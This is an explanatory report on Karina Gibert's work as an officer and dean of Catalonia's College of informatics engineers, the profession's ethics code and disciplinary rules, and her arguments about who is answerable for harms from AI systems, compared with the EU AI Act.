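# Karina Gibert and professional ethics for informatics engineers in Catalonia

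## What is the College, and what has Gibert done in it?

Karina Gibert is a Catalan computer scientist. She is a full professor at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona and an officer of the Col·legi Oficial d'Enginyeria en Informàtica de Catalunya (COEINF, or the College), which represents her profession, informatics engineering. "Informatics engineer" is the Spanish and Catalan title for a graduate in computer engineering or computer science. Gibert became a vice-dean of the College in 2017, moved to its equality and ethics portfolio in 2020, and became dean in 2023.

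A professional college in Spain is a corporation, similar to a bar association or a medical council, through which the members of one profession in one territory deal with government, defend their interests and oversee each other's conduct. Lawyers call it a public-law corporation because a legislature creates it and gives it some public functions, although it belongs to its members and is not part of the civil service. The members elect a dean, who is in effect the president, and vice-deans, who each lead an area of work. Gibert's deanship is therefore not an academic rank, and it is unrelated to her university chair at UPC.

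### The law that created it

The Parliament of Catalonia created the College with Law 3/2001 of 9 April 2001, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2001). Article 1 establishes the College as a public-law corporation with its own legal personality, and Article 2 limits its territory to Catalonia. Under Article 4, the College deals with the Department of Justice on institutional matters and with the department then in charge of universities and research on matters concerning the profession.

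Article 3 opens the College to people who ask to join and hold a full degree in informatics, an older science degree with an informatics section from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, or a recognised foreign equivalent. Joining is therefore voluntary, and the College can discipline only its members. For the first two years, anyone with a doctorate in informatics could also apply, as could graduates of other subjects who worked mainly in Catalonia and could prove at least five years in the job. Parliament attributed this wider access to the particular way the profession had developed there, which presumably means that many people doing the work had trained in something else. A parallel law of the same date set up a separate college for technical engineers, who held a shorter degree.

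Parliament gave several reasons in the preamble. Computing had grown quickly over the previous 25 years, Catalonia had led the rest of Spain in it, and the legislators wanted to keep that lead. They also wanted an organisation to defend the profession's interests and regulate its practice, which would provide guarantees for citizens. They seem to have worried that the College might be too exclusive, because they wrote that it would avoid any corporate spirit that hindered the information society, and would make agreements with other associations of computing professionals whatever degree their members held.

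The remaining reason in the preamble, and the one most related to ethics, is that the College would help to fulfil Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution, which requires the law to limit the use of computing to protect people's honour, privacy and full exercise of their rights. So the idea that informatics engineers owe something to the people whose data they handle goes back to the founding text. But Parliament included no mechanism for putting it into practice, and none of the founding law's four articles deals with professional conduct. The working rules came from the general legislation on colleges and from the College's own statutes.

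The law gave the job of founding the College to the board of an existing association, the Associació Catalana d'Enginyers en Informàtica, with three extra representatives. They had ten months to approve provisional statutes, and then had to call an assembly to adopt final ones and elect the officers. In her own account of her career, Gibert counts herself a member of the College since 1991, with membership number 345. The College was not founded until ten years later, so 1991 is most likely the year she joined the association.

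AQU Catalunya's *Acord marc de col·laboració* (2016) illustrates the College's ordinary work. It is a framework agreement between the College and AQU Catalunya, the agency that evaluates Catalan universities. Eduard Martín Lineros, an earlier dean of the College, signed it in July 2016. The parties described the College's purposes, under a 2006 Catalan law on the professions, as watching over the good practice of informatics engineering and working with the administration to represent and defend its practitioners. Under the agreement, the College would supply working engineers to the agency's pool of experts, who help to assess degree courses.

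### From vice-dean to dean

Gibert has taught at UPC since 1990 and has a doctorate in informatics, with specialities in computational statistics and artificial intelligence. She researches how to turn data into knowledge that people can use to make decisions, in fields such as health, social services and environmental management. She also researches AI systems whose results a person can explain. She co-founded the university's research centre for data science and AI, IDEAI, in 2018 and has directed it since 2021.

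Her first post on the College's board matched that research. She was vice-dean for big data, data science and AI from May 2017 to June 2020, according to UIB's *Prof. Karina Gibert* (2023), a CV on the University of the Balearic Islands website dated 20 September 2023. An author's note from those years, Revista IDEES's *Karina Gibert*, lists the same title and her work on Catalonia.AI, the Catalan government's AI strategy, which she helped to write. In May 2018 she also founded donesCOEINF, the College's commission on the gender gap in the profession.

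In June 2020 she changed portfolio. *Prof. Karina Gibert*, a one-page UPC CV from 2022, lists her as *vicedegana de presidència per a Igualtat i Ètica*, vice-dean for equality and ethics. The words *de presidència* suggest a post close to the dean's office.

Very little is on record about the ethics half of the job. Gibert's CVs list the title and dates but no duties, and no annual report or election programme with an ethics agenda for those years has been found. The equality half is easier to follow, since donesCOEINF was already running and in June 2021 she co-founded a similar women's group for all of Spain.

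The closest thing to ethics activity is two outside appointments. She joined the advisory committee of the Catalan Observatory for Ethics in AI in December 2020, and the ethics committee of CIDAI, the centre for applied AI set up under the Catalan strategy, in May 2021. Both fall within her term, but she lists them as her own memberships, without the label "representative of the College" that she uses elsewhere in her CV, so counting them as College work would be a guess. She had also advised the European Commission on AI ethics from September 2019 to April 2020, just before she took the portfolio. That may be why she got it, or the timing may be a coincidence.

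*Karina Gibert*, her university homepage, gives both April 2023 (at the top) and June 2020 (further down) as the start of her deanship. The June 2020 date is a mistake, because later in the same paragraph she describes herself as a past vice-dean for ethics, from 2020 to 2023, and she was still vice-dean in her 2022 CV. Most likely, someone changed the title when she was promoted and left the old date next to it.

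That leaves April or May. The CV of September 2023 gives May, while the city council's *Interview with Karina Gibert, AI and data science specialist* (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2025) gives April. They could both be right if she was elected in April and took over in May. April is better supported, because the top of her homepage gives it too.

She was still dean in May 2025, when the city published that interview. Whether she remains dean in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

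### Speaking for the profession elsewhere

Much of what Gibert has done as an officer of the College has taken place on other bodies' committees. In the CV of September 2023 she separates the seats she holds on behalf of an organisation from those she holds as an expert. Four of the representative seats are for the College or the General Council:

- the big data committee of UNE, Spain's national standards body, for the College, since September 2017
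- UNE's AI committee, also for the College, since December 2019
- the AI committee of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, for the General Council, since March 2021
- a commission on international quality labels at ANECA, the Spanish agency that evaluates universities, for the General Council, since March 2021

The General Council coordinates and represents all of Spain's official colleges of informatics engineering. Gibert has been one of its vice-presidents since 2023, so she now has a role in both the national and Catalan organisations.

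The standards seats are less prominent than a place on a government advisory board but may matter more. Committees of this kind write the technical specifications that companies follow when they build or buy a system, and that contracts and regulators can then cite. A professional college cannot tell a company how to test an AI system, but its representative can argue over the wording of the standard the company will use. There is no record of what Gibert argued for in these committees, and a seat alone is no evidence of influence. Both UNE seats began while she held the data and AI portfolio, so they did not come from the ethics post, although she kept them while she held it.

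Her place on the Catalan government's Data Ethics Committee is harder to classify. The committee is consultative, so the government doesn't have to follow its recommendations. According to *Data Ethics Committee of the Government of Catalonia*, from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), it advises the government on the ethics of advanced data use, with or without AI, and spreads good practice among departments. AOC, the consortium that runs digital services for Catalan public bodies, reported that the committee had 25 members and was chaired by Núria Espuny, the government's director general of digital administration. Three of the places are for professionals in the sector.

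In *Com ho fa l'Administració per governar les dades en temps d'IA?*, Canals (2024) introduced a video conversation with Gibert and described her as dean of the College and a member of this committee. She probably fills one of the three professional places, but it is unclear whether she is there for the College or for her own expertise. Her CV lists her only as a member of the committee.

The dates conflict here too. AOC says the committee was created in October 2023 and held its second meeting in January 2024, but Gibert dates her membership to 2021 on her homepage and to 2022 in the later CV. She finished that CV a month before the committee formally existed, so she can't have misremembered the date after the event. Perhaps the government chose people well before the formal launch, or an earlier group did the preparatory work.

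Gibert appears to have taken on other roles in a personal capacity. The mayoral decree that named the members of Barcelona's advisory council on AI, ethics and digital rights in March 2023 (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2023) lists her affiliation as "UPC", not the College. She has also given the Spanish Senate expert advice on regulating new technologies and, by her own account, has sat on the board of the Catalan government's programme on health and AI since 2023. She may well have raised the profession's concerns in these roles, but she did not hold them as its delegate.

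The same caution applies to her honours. The General Council's national award for digital outreach, which she received in 2022, the year before she became its vice-president, did come from the profession. The Parliament of Catalonia's Gold Medal of Honour recognises her more widely. FIB (2026), the UPC computing school where she teaches, quoted the resolution, which honours "her contribution to the governance of artificial intelligence" and her work to raise awareness of its ethical use. The quoted wording does not mention the College. The school's notice is dated March 2026, but the ceremony it announces took place on 29 October 2025, according to APDCAT's *Medalles Parlament* (2025), an events notice from the Catalan data protection authority.

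### The College's other voice on AI

Others besides Gibert have spoken about AI for the College, and not all of its work on the subject should be credited to her. By 2023 it had a separate vice-dean for AI, Javier Vázquez-Salceda, who also teaches at UPC. He heads a research group, part of IDEAI, that Gibert led from 2013 to 2016, so the College's expertise on AI comes at least partly from one small academic circle.

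In his 2023 slides *De la IA Generativa a la IA Responsable* ("From Generative AI to Responsible AI"), Vázquez-Salceda described an AI system as a chain that runs from sources of knowledge and data, through a model, to a product and its users. He put people at each stage: authors, knowledge engineers, data engineers and developers. He asked whether the data respect people's rights and were obtained lawfully and ethically, whether the model does some good and anyone has reduced its risks, and what the finished system will do to the person using it.

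He applied this to a few cases. A program that makes faces look older fails at the start because its makers built it on facial images they had not obtained ethically, and he wondered whether anybody really needs pictures of themselves looking older or younger. He advised developers who want to add ChatGPT to a product to ask first whether they need it, since many other dialogue technologies do meet the standard. Anyone retraining a language model, he said, should first check whether the original was made responsibly.

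Vázquez-Salceda criticised the makers of generative AI for not having followed the principles of responsible AI up to then, though he did not think the technology was bad in itself. He thought regulation would not be enough without training for developers and users. One of his examples was a foreign resident who asks ChatGPT how to renew a residence permit, gets wrong dates and steps with no clear warning, and loses the right to stay. Another was faulty, automatically generated code that causes a shutdown or an accident. He asked whether the AI or the human who used it would then be responsible, but gave no answer on the slide. He also raised, again as a question, the possibility of certifying responsible AI systems.

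He was giving his own views in a talk, not stating College policy. He signed the slides as vice-dean and as a member of the *Grup Intercol·legial de Treball en IA*, a working group on AI that several Catalan professional colleges run. The industrial engineers' college hosts the slides on its website. There is little else on record about the group, and it is unclear whether Gibert has taken part in it.

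## What do the profession's codes require, and whom do they bind?

Two other texts contain the rules on professional conduct that the founding law lacks. The College's own code of ethics describes good conduct in general terms, while the General Statutes set out the offences, procedure and penalties. The statutes apply to all of Spain's official colleges of informatics engineering and their General Council, and the Spanish government approved them in BOE's *Real Decreto 518/2015, de 19 de junio* (2015).

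The College can discipline only its members, so someone who has never joined can build the same systems for the same clients without answering to it. Under the General Statutes, even a suspended member can keep working, though Catalan law may be stricter on this point.

### The College's code of ethics

No copy of the College's own text has turned up, and its date and authors are unknown. The available source is a second-hand English summary of the text's opening statement, which gives the drafters' aims but none of the detailed rules that may follow.

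The code starts from the idea that informatics engineers' work affects the people they deal with directly and, ultimately, society as a whole. Its two principles are that engineers should always put the general interest above the individual's and that the parties to any agreement should reach a reasonable balance of rights and obligations. The first principle is more demanding because the people a system affects often have no contract with anybody. For example, an agreement can be fair to both a software company and a hospital without protecting the patients.

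The drafters wanted the code to lead to repair rather than punishment. They saw no need to penalise an accused person who understands, admits and corrects the mistake. This approach seems sensible for a reversible billing error, but less so where the harm is permanent. The drafters also hoped that publicising the code would make engineers more aware of the effects of what they do or fail to do, and that society would respect the profession more as a result.

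The code is addressed to College members, to any other professionals or companies that want to adopt it, and to society as a whole. Article 10 of the General Statutes gives a college disciplinary power over its members, but there is no equivalent power over outsiders who adopt its code, so their adoption is little more than a promise. A company could write the code into its contracts or staff rules, but then the company or a court would enforce it, not the College.

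The summary does not mention AI. The full code may cover it, and the general principles would apply to AI work anyway. *Consideraciones sobre la competencia de ética en ingeniería* (2025), a conference paper on teaching ethics to engineers, states that every engineering college has a code of ethics and that the codes agree on the basics. The full code therefore probably includes ordinary duties such as competence and confidentiality, but this is a guess.

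It is also unknown whether the College revised the code while Gibert was vice-dean for ethics or dean. The College's publications should show this, because Article 8 requires each college to publish an annual report that includes any changes to its code, and Article 5 requires it to put the code's contents online for the public. No document connects Gibert with the text. In a CV written a few months after she became dean, Gibert (2023) lists committees, prizes and working groups in detail but no part in writing or revising a code, and she does not mention one on her homepage. Because she records her work so thoroughly, this is weak evidence that she did not write the code.

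There may also be a national code. Article 30 makes the General Council responsible for guaranteeing that a single code applies to the whole profession, and an article in the magazine of AENOR, a Spanish standards and certification body, lists this among the Council's aims. No text of such a code has been found, so it is unclear whether one exists and, if so, whether it replaced the College's.

### From complaint to penalty

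Membership is voluntary under Article 16.2 unless a law provides otherwise. But under Article 19, anyone who joins accepts the rules and customs of professional ethics and the college's disciplinary system, and must work honestly, diligently and competently.

Cases often begin with a complaint. Under Article 6, each college must have a service for complaints from consumers or users who have hired a professional, and from consumer organisations on their behalf. The service can suggest an out-of-court settlement, pass the file to the disciplinary bodies or close it. People who were harmed but did not hire the engineer have no guaranteed access to this service. They can write to the General Council, since Article 4.4 allows anyone to complain to it about any matter concerning the profession.

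The college's board decides whether to open a disciplinary case and appoints an investigator with more than ten years in the profession to gather the evidence. Before imposing a penalty, the board must hear the college's ethics commission, if there is one, but under Article 58.3 it doesn't have to follow the commission's report. It is not clear whether the college has a commission.

The board then decides the case, unless the college's own rules give that job to another body. The dean chairs the board, so by default Gibert would have chaired it for any disciplinary decision since 2023 and taken part in earlier ones as a vice-dean. There is no record of the College deciding a case in those years. A member who disagrees with a decision has a month to appeal, normally to the General Council, and can then go to the administrative courts.

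The text in the BOE divides offences into three levels. The table leaves out offences that only officers can commit and those about a college's internal affairs.

| Level | Conduct that could arise in a member's work | Penalty | Time limit for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Breaking the statutes or the college's decisions, if nothing worse applies | Private or public reprimand, or both | Six months |
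| Serious | Repeating a minor offence within twelve months; failing to inform consumers and users about the work | Suspension of membership for one to six months | One year |
| Very serious | Repeating a serious offence within twelve months; negligent work that gravely harms the recipients of the service; breaking the rules of practice, especially the duty to inform recipients, with grave harm to them; abusive practices that seriously harm consumers or users; attacks on people's dignity in the course of work | Suspension of membership for six months to two years | Two years |

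A member also cannot hold a post in the college while suspended. If a member commits very serious offences repeatedly within four years, the penalty is expulsion, which needs a two-thirds majority of the body deciding the case. The General Council can readmit an expelled member after three years. The penalties do not include fines.

For an ordinary member, breaking the code of ethics seems to fall under the catch-all for minor offences, which carries a reprimand. It is a more serious offence only if the same conduct also fits the definition of one. For people with a post in the General Council, acting against the profession's code is itself a serious offence, and this rule would apply to Gibert as one of the Council's vice-presidents. The Council, not the College, would judge the case, because Article 58 gives it disciplinary power over its own officers and the colleges' boards.

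The General Statutes are also hard to reconcile with the code's preference for repair. The code allows correcting a mistake to take the place of a penalty, whereas Article 62.6 adds a duty to correct the defects to every penalty. The board must weigh the damage, the degree of intent or negligence, and any defiance during the proceedings, but the Statutes don't list repair as a factor. A board might choose not to open a case against someone who had already fixed the problem. Article 63 also lets the General Council end a member's disciplinary liability by its own decision, which would be another way to be lenient.

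Colleges must include anonymous statistics on disciplinary cases in their annual reports, with the offence and the penalty. No figures for the College were found, so it is unknown how often such cases occur there.

### Which rules prevail in Catalonia

The penalties in the table may not apply in Barcelona. When the Spanish government approved the General Statutes, it added that they do not affect any rules that the autonomous communities, within their powers, make for colleges in their own territory. Article 3 also includes regional laws on professional colleges among the rules that colleges must follow. So where a valid Catalan law sets a different penalty, that penalty should prevail.

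The law in question is Law 7/2006, the Catalan law on the professions. If it provides for fines or for barring a person from practice, an engineer in Catalonia could face penalties much heavier than a suspended membership. The penalties in this law and in the College's 2015 statutes have not been confirmed for this report.

The Catalan college of industrial engineers has the same arrangement. Its statutes, *Estatuts COEIC 2019* (Diari Oficial de la Generalitat de Catalunya, 2019), give it disciplinary power over its members on the terms set by the law and its own rules. A Catalan college's statutes therefore only partly determine its disciplinary power, and a bar on practice would need a basis in law. The General Statutes are best read as the national default.

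### An invented case

Suppose an engineer in Barcelona builds a model that ranks patients in a hospital's emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. She never tests it on people with kidney disease and doesn't tell the hospital. The model ranks some of these patients too low, and they wait for hours and suffer lasting harm. This hypothetical case uses the national penalties.

If she is a member, the hospital can complain to the College because it hired her. The patients did not hire her, so they would have to write to the General Council, find a consumer organisation willing to act, or hope that the board opens a case on its own initiative.

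The board would then need to decide whether she was negligent. The duty to work competently doesn't specify how many groups of patients she should have tested, so the board would probably look at what careful engineers normally do. A published technical standard would help.

The most obvious charge is negligent work that gravely harms the recipients of a professional service, a very serious offence under Article 61.1.f. But it is unclear whether the recipients include the patients or only the hospital, which ordered the model. If only the hospital counts, the patients' injuries matter only to the extent that they harm the hospital. Including the patients would make the charge fit well and seems closer to the purpose of the rule and to the code's principle about the general interest, but a defence lawyer would certainly argue for the narrower reading. Her silence about the missing test could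 support a separate charge under Article 61.1.g, which covers grave harm caused by breaking the rules of practice, especially the duty to inform the recipient. The same ambiguity about who counts as a recipient affects that charge.

She could also escape discipline because of the time limit. The College has two years to act on a very serious offence, counted from when she committed it. If that means the day she delivered the model, and the hospital notices the pattern in the third year, the College can no longer act. The limit is a weakness when the work is an AI system, because an error that affects a small group may not show up until somebody compares many cases.

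If the board finds against her, it suspends her membership for between six months and two years and orders her to correct the defect. She may need the hospital's cooperation to do so, since the model now runs on its computers. The College can publicise the penalty once it is final, which may hurt someone who depends on her reputation more than the suspension does. But she can start work for another hospital the next day. Resigning from the College would not formally end the case, because resignation is not one of the ways disciplinary liability ends, but suspending someone who has already left would achieve very little.

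If she did the same work but had never joined, the College could not open a case, reprimand her or order a repair, even if she had publicly adopted its code. The injured patients could still sue, as they could if she were a member, because under Article 57.2 discipline does not replace any other legal liability. The hospital and the company that supplied the model may also have duties under the European Union's AI Act.

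The College has no authority over the company in either version. If a manager cancelled the missing test to save money, the College could still discipline only the engineer who delivered the model, and only if she had joined. That seems unfair to the people who join, and it gives an engineer with a nervous employer a reason not to join.

Compulsory membership would fix part of this, though it would do nothing about the manager, and Article 16.2 leaves room for a law that requires it. There are good arguments against such a law. The CNMC, Spain's competition authority, accepts that colleges help clients who can't judge a professional's work for themselves. But its *Informe sobre la propuesta de código deontológico de actuación profesional* (2025), a review of another profession's code, warned that unnecessary restrictions on professional work reduce supply and raise prices. The CNMC had earlier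 told the dental technicians to remove any reference to compulsory membership from their code unless a national law required it. These effects could be especially strong in informatics, since many people in the field trained in something else.

### A Spanish engineering code that does cover AI

The code that the CNMC was reviewing belongs to the industrial technical engineers, a different profession that works on things such as machinery and electrical installations. *Propuesta de Código Deontológico y de Actuación Profesional* (2024), by the Consejo General de Colegios Oficiales de Graduados e Ingenieros Técnicos Industriales de España (COGITI), is a draft of thirty articles to replace a code from 2009. COGITI approved the draft on 21 September 2024 and put it online for comment two days later, according to its *Informe sobre las observaciones planteadas a la propuesta de código deontológico*.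 Nobody commented, and the CNMC suggested that COGITI might not have publicised the draft enough among its members.

Since a 2024 reform, general councils and national colleges have had to send any new or amended code to the CNMC before approving it. The CNMC checks that each restriction is necessary and proportionate, and a council that rejects its comments must publicly explain why. By April 2025 the CNMC had reviewed only two codes under this procedure, this one and the dental technicians', so the General Council of informatics colleges had not completed the procedure for a new or revised code. The College could still have changed its own code, because the procedure does not cover regional colleges.

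Article 30 of the draft requires engineers who use AI in their professional practice to do so ethically and within the principles of legality, transparency and safety. They remain responsible for their decisions and for supervising the results. They must be able to justify anything they recommend or do with AI's help, explain it to clients and others concerned, and understand the logic of the algorithms behind it. They must also comply with data protection law and report other professionals' improper or illegal use of AI to the authorities or the relevant college.

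The clause on responsibility is the most useful part, because under it an engineer cannot blame the software for a bad calculation. The clause on explanation goes too far if taken literally. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model produces an answer, so a strict college could treat almost any use of one as a breach. COGITI presumably meant that engineers should understand a tool well enough to check and defend its output. That would be a reasonable rule, but the draft isn't worded that way.

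Article 30 would also fit informatics engineers poorly, because COGITI wrote it for people who use AI in their work, not people who build it. In the triage case, it would suit an engineer at the hospital who relied on the model's rankings, but it doesn't cover which groups of patients the developer should test the model on, or what she should tell the buyer about the tests she left out. The draft's general rules fit her situation better. Article 7 requires due diligence, and Article 10 gives absolute priority to the safety, health and welfare of society and of clients.

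Article 14, which is not about AI, might have helped her most. Under it, an employed engineer keeps her intellectual independence in professional matters, and her position as an employee must not unduly influence her technical judgement or stop her following the code. With a rule like that, she could tell the manager who cancelled the test that she was not free to agree. The General Statutes for informatics engineers are vaguer. Their Article 18 gives members a right to the College's protection in matters that affect them as professionals, but she would have to persuade the College that this includes backing her against her employer.

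## Who does Gibert say is answerable for an AI system?

Gibert holds people answerable for AI systems, and not only engineers. Her clearest statement dates from May 2025, when Barcelona's city council interviewed her as a professor and as dean of the College. She said that the risks lie with "the people who create, manage and use it" and are not inherent in AI. She didn't say how much of the responsibility each group bears.

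She also didn't say what kind of responsibility she meant. If engineers are morally responsible for the effects they could foresee, other people can fairly blame them for the harm. If they are professionally accountable, a college can judge their work and penalise them. If they are legally liable, a court or regulator can make them pay. An engineer can have one kind of responsibility without another. For example, the engineer in the triage case who never joined the College can be blamed and perhaps sued, but the College can't discipline her.

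Gibert makes a general version of the moral claim. Research for this report found no record of her making the professional or legal claim, and no statement by the College on the question.

### Her statements, 2020 to 2025

In the earliest relevant text, *Intel·ligència Artificial, mite o realitat?* (December 2020), Gibert wrote that organisations could now use massive amounts of data, limited only by the ethics and scruples of whoever collects and exploits it. She left the ethics of AI for another article. She signed as a UPC professor and deputy director of its AI research centre. She did not mention the College, although she was then its vice-dean for equality and ethics.

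She did discuss explanation, and wanted any model that supports decisions to justify its results in terms people can understand. If an algorithm wrongly recommends *Star Wars*, you can ignore the recommendation, so the reasons for it hardly matter. But if an algorithm recommends that a mayor resurface one street and not another, the mayor needs to know why. She also wanted users to be able to find out what an application does, what data it takes and which of their rights it might infringe.

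In September 2021 Gibert seemed to put the responsibility mainly on users. Bruguera (2021) interviewed her in *Que les dones no facin carreres tecnologiques no es tria lliure*, which listed her College post among her titles. She compared AI to a knife, which is useful in a kitchen and dangerous in the hands of a killer. She said that technology is neutral and that people make it more or less ethical by how they use it.

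This is hard to reconcile with her other statements. A credit model that learned only from men's loans will treat women badly even if the bank uses it as intended, so the fault is in the model before anyone uses it. She probably didn't hold the neutral view strictly even then. In the same interview she asked for the sector to develop ethically from the base up, and a year earlier she had written that models trained on biased data make biased predictions. The knife comparison fits AI in general, which can do good or harm, better than it fits any particular system.

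By November 2023, Gibert was giving examples of harm that starts with the design. *Artificial Intelligence in Science and Engineering* (Gibert, 2023), a set of slides for an energy research institute at UPC that she signed as professor and dean, describes planners who designed a new bus network from a survey of passengers on the existing buses. The data left out people who didn't take the bus because the old network served them too badly, so the new network improves the lines for people who already ride. She also described video-call software that recognises white men with short hair better than other people when it adds a background. She labelled both examples "badly chosen data".

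The slides also contain the phrases "ethics from design" and "beyond the law", next to the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. These phrases may summarise the guidelines more than her own position, but one of her examples also suggests she thinks engineers can owe people more than the law requires. A water company publishes a district's aggregated consumption every half hour from smart meters. This breaks no law, but she asked whether anonymising the data was enough.

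Gibert made her strongest criticism of the people who build AI in a 2024 article for the yearbook of CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre on international affairs, writing again as professor and dean. She blamed bias on widespread malpractice (*mala praxi*) in the sector. Developers often train a system on the first data set within reach, without designing a sample or an experiment to decide what the data should contain. If a company trains an application on its own employees and they are all white men, the application will work badly for, say, older Black women. She added that companies invest too little in testing trained models before putting them into service.

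As a remedy, she proposed a certificate describing the composition of the training data, like the list of ingredients on processed food. A buyer could then check whether the data represent the people the system will be used on.

In January 2025, speaking as a professor and dean, Gibert told Rybalchenko in *We need to turn the education system upside down to its core* that the shortage of women in the teams that design technology leads to biased AI. She repeated this to the city council in May, adding that women hold only 9% of specialist technology jobs in Catalonia. She said that an organisation with fewer than ten specialists therefore has no female perspective in its technology. If organisations hired at random from that pool, about 39% of ten-person teams would still have no women.

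Mixed teams may notice problems that others miss, but they don't replace the sampling Gibert asked for in 2024, because having women on the team can't correct a model whose data include no women.

### What she asks of everyone else

After developers, Gibert gives companies the most attention. In the CIDOB article she wrote that it is up to the organisation to use the time AI saves to make work less stressful, not for mass layoffs. She also told the city council that the decision to dismiss people lies with companies, not with the technology. In June 2024 she spoke on companies' responsibility at a business technology fair, where the programme listed her under the College. In their summary, DES's *AI for business and corporate responsibility* (2024), the organisers promised practical strategies for adopting AI ethically, but the summary is not a record of what she said.

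She gives governments a smaller role in these texts, though she objects to companies launching, without oversight, tools that violate fundamental rights, which implies that someone should oversee them. She says users and parents should learn enough to know what they are agreeing to.

She wrote in the yearbook that the European approach to AI ethics calls for intelligent assistants more than fully autonomous systems, so that AI has no agency of its own. That would keep a person responsible for each decision, but only if the person can judge it. In the 2025 interview, she described a machine on a production line that detects faults better than the operator, who then only has to supervise its alerts. The operator can reject a false alert but may never see a fault that the machine missed. It would be unfair to blame the operator for missed faults, so responsibility returns to whoever built the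 machine or decided to rely on it.

### The argument, and how far it goes

Gibert has not set out her view as a formal argument. Put together from these statements, it would go roughly like this:

1. The risks of AI come from the people who create, manage and use it.
2. Some of the harm comes from choices made during development, such as which data to use and how much to test.
3. Developers can foresee much of this harm and have methods for reducing it.
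4. People who could have foreseen and reduced a harm, and didn't, are morally responsible for it.
5. So developers are morally responsible for a good part of the harm their systems do.

Gibert states the first two premises. The word "malpractice" implies the third, since it would be odd to accuse a sector of malpractice over something it could not have known or avoided. She seems to take the fourth, an ordinary moral principle, for granted.

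The third premise is the weakest. It holds up well for the bus network, because statisticians have long known that a survey of customers leaves out people who aren't customers. It has also held for face analysis since at least 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which showed that commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. A developer who skips such a check today can't plausibly claim to be surprised by the result. Gibert (2025) lists the study in the references of *Intel·ligència Artificial Impacte Social i riscos democràtics*.

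But in her 2020 article, Gibert wrote that there were still no solid criteria for identifying or measuring bias in data. A careful developer may know that a data set is probably biased without knowing against whom or by how much. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is in an even harder position, because customers will use it in ways nobody on the team has thought of. It is therefore fair to hold developers responsible for looking for likely failures and disclosing what they did not check, but less fair to hold them responsible for every failure that later occurs.

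Gibert's argument does not imply that developers should answer to a professional college or a court. To argue for professional accountability, she would need to add that other informatics engineers are the right people to judge a developer's choices, and perhaps that everyone who builds AI systems should have to join a college. Her use of "malpractice", a word associated with negligent doctors, hints at this, but she applies it to a whole sector and then proposes certifying data, not disciplining anyone. As dean, she presumably thinks that members should answer to the College, which its statutes already require.

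No source has been found in which Gibert says whether an injured person should be able to sue the engineer, the company or both.

### Shared work and employers' orders

An obvious objection is that no single engineer controls the result. For the credit model, bank staff recorded the loans over many years, somebody else chose which records to use, an engineer trained the model, and a manager approved it. Each can truthfully say the outcome depended on the others.

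Gibert partly accepts this. She talks about teams, companies and the sector, rarely about an individual engineer, and in 2025 she called for "all of us together" to act responsibly. This avoids scapegoating one person, but it leaves unclear what each team member should have done.

A better reply, which Gibert does not give, is that people can be responsible for their own part without controlling the whole. The engineer who trained the credit model could have counted the women in the data and told the manager that there were none. If she did, she did most of what anyone could ask of her, and the manager who launched the model anyway is more to blame. If she didn't check, others' failure to check is a poor excuse. This reply is weaker when the harm comes from many small contributions, none of them clearly wrong.

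The objection about employers is harder for Gibert to answer. A company decides what a system is for, how long the team has and how much testing to pay for. Gibert is agreeing with the objection when she complains about too little investment in testing and says that layoffs are a company's choice. She doesn't say in any of these texts what an engineer should do when the employer refuses to pay for the tests.

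The best answer, again not Gibert's, is that an order reduces an engineer's responsibility without removing it. Engineers often know about dangers that their managers can't see, so they should at least report them in writing, and they should refuse to declare a system safe if they believe it isn't. How much more they should do depends on what they could lose. It is reasonable to expect a senior engineer with other job offers to refuse outright, but less reasonable to expect it of a junior engineer on a temporary contract. This is a good argument for rules that protect engineers who refuse, but it doesn't reduce the responsibility of an engineer who owns the company.

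### The "heroic engineer"

Josep Maria Basart of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) and Montse Serra of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) made a broader objection in a 2013 paper, "Engineering ethics beyond engineers' ethics". Basart summarised it in *L'ètica de l'enginyeria en el segle XXI* (2013), arguing that people often confuse the ethics of engineering with the ethics of engineers, and then imagine a heroic, individualist engineer strong enough to meet every moral challenge alone. Real engineers work in a network of other people, organisations and groups. Basart and Serra wanted everyone affected to take part in discussion at various stages of the work, through democratic channels that consider their responsibilities and commitments as well as their needs.

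No reply from Gibert to Basart and Serra has been found, and she may not need to make one, since she already extends responsibility well beyond engineers to those who create, manage and use AI. She also worries about energy use, which Basart and Serra gave as one reason for their approach and which no engineer could solve alone. In 2020 she cited an estimate that running the world's 500,000 data centres would take 2.5 million wind turbines, and in 2025 she objected to offering ChatGPT to everyone as a toy because of the energy and water it consumes.

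Gibert mostly wants the public to understand AI so that people can choose how to deal with it, whereas Basart wanted those affected to have a say while engineers and companies are still making the decisions. The 2013 argument seems stronger on this point, because a patient ranked by an emergency department's algorithm cannot realistically choose another system, however well informed they are.

Engineers remain responsible, though. Basart and Serra accepted that professionals have a central role, and somebody still has to know whether the team tested the model on patients with kidney disease. Wider participation can help decide which risks are acceptable, but it can't replace the engineer's duty to find out what the risks are and report them honestly.

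### Where the AI Act puts the duties

The AI Act also focuses on organisations. Its main duties fall on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency triage. Several of these duties resemble what Gibert asks for.

| What Gibert asks for | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen training data | Data must be relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 10) | Provider |
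| Proper testing before launch | Test the system and manage its risks (Article 9) | Provider |
| Results that people can understand | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output (Article 13); explain certain decisions to the people affected (Article 86) | Provider; deployer |
| A person in charge | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14); assign competent people to do so (Article 26) | Provider; deployer |
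| A certificate of what the data contain | No exact equivalent; instructions must describe the training data where appropriate (Article 13) | Provider |

The overlap is smaller than the table suggests, because two of Gibert's own examples, the bus survey and the video-call software, would probably fall outside the high-risk category. A developer could therefore repeat both mistakes without breaching these duties, though her moral claim would still cover them.

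An employed engineer is normally neither a provider nor a deployer. If the triage model breaks the rules on data, the authorities can fine the company that sold it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for a small company, whichever is lower). They would not fine the engineer who chose the data. But a provider under the Act can be an individual, so an engineer who sells a system under her own name has all of a provider's duties. The Act leaves most questions of compensation, including whom the injured patients can sue, to other laws.

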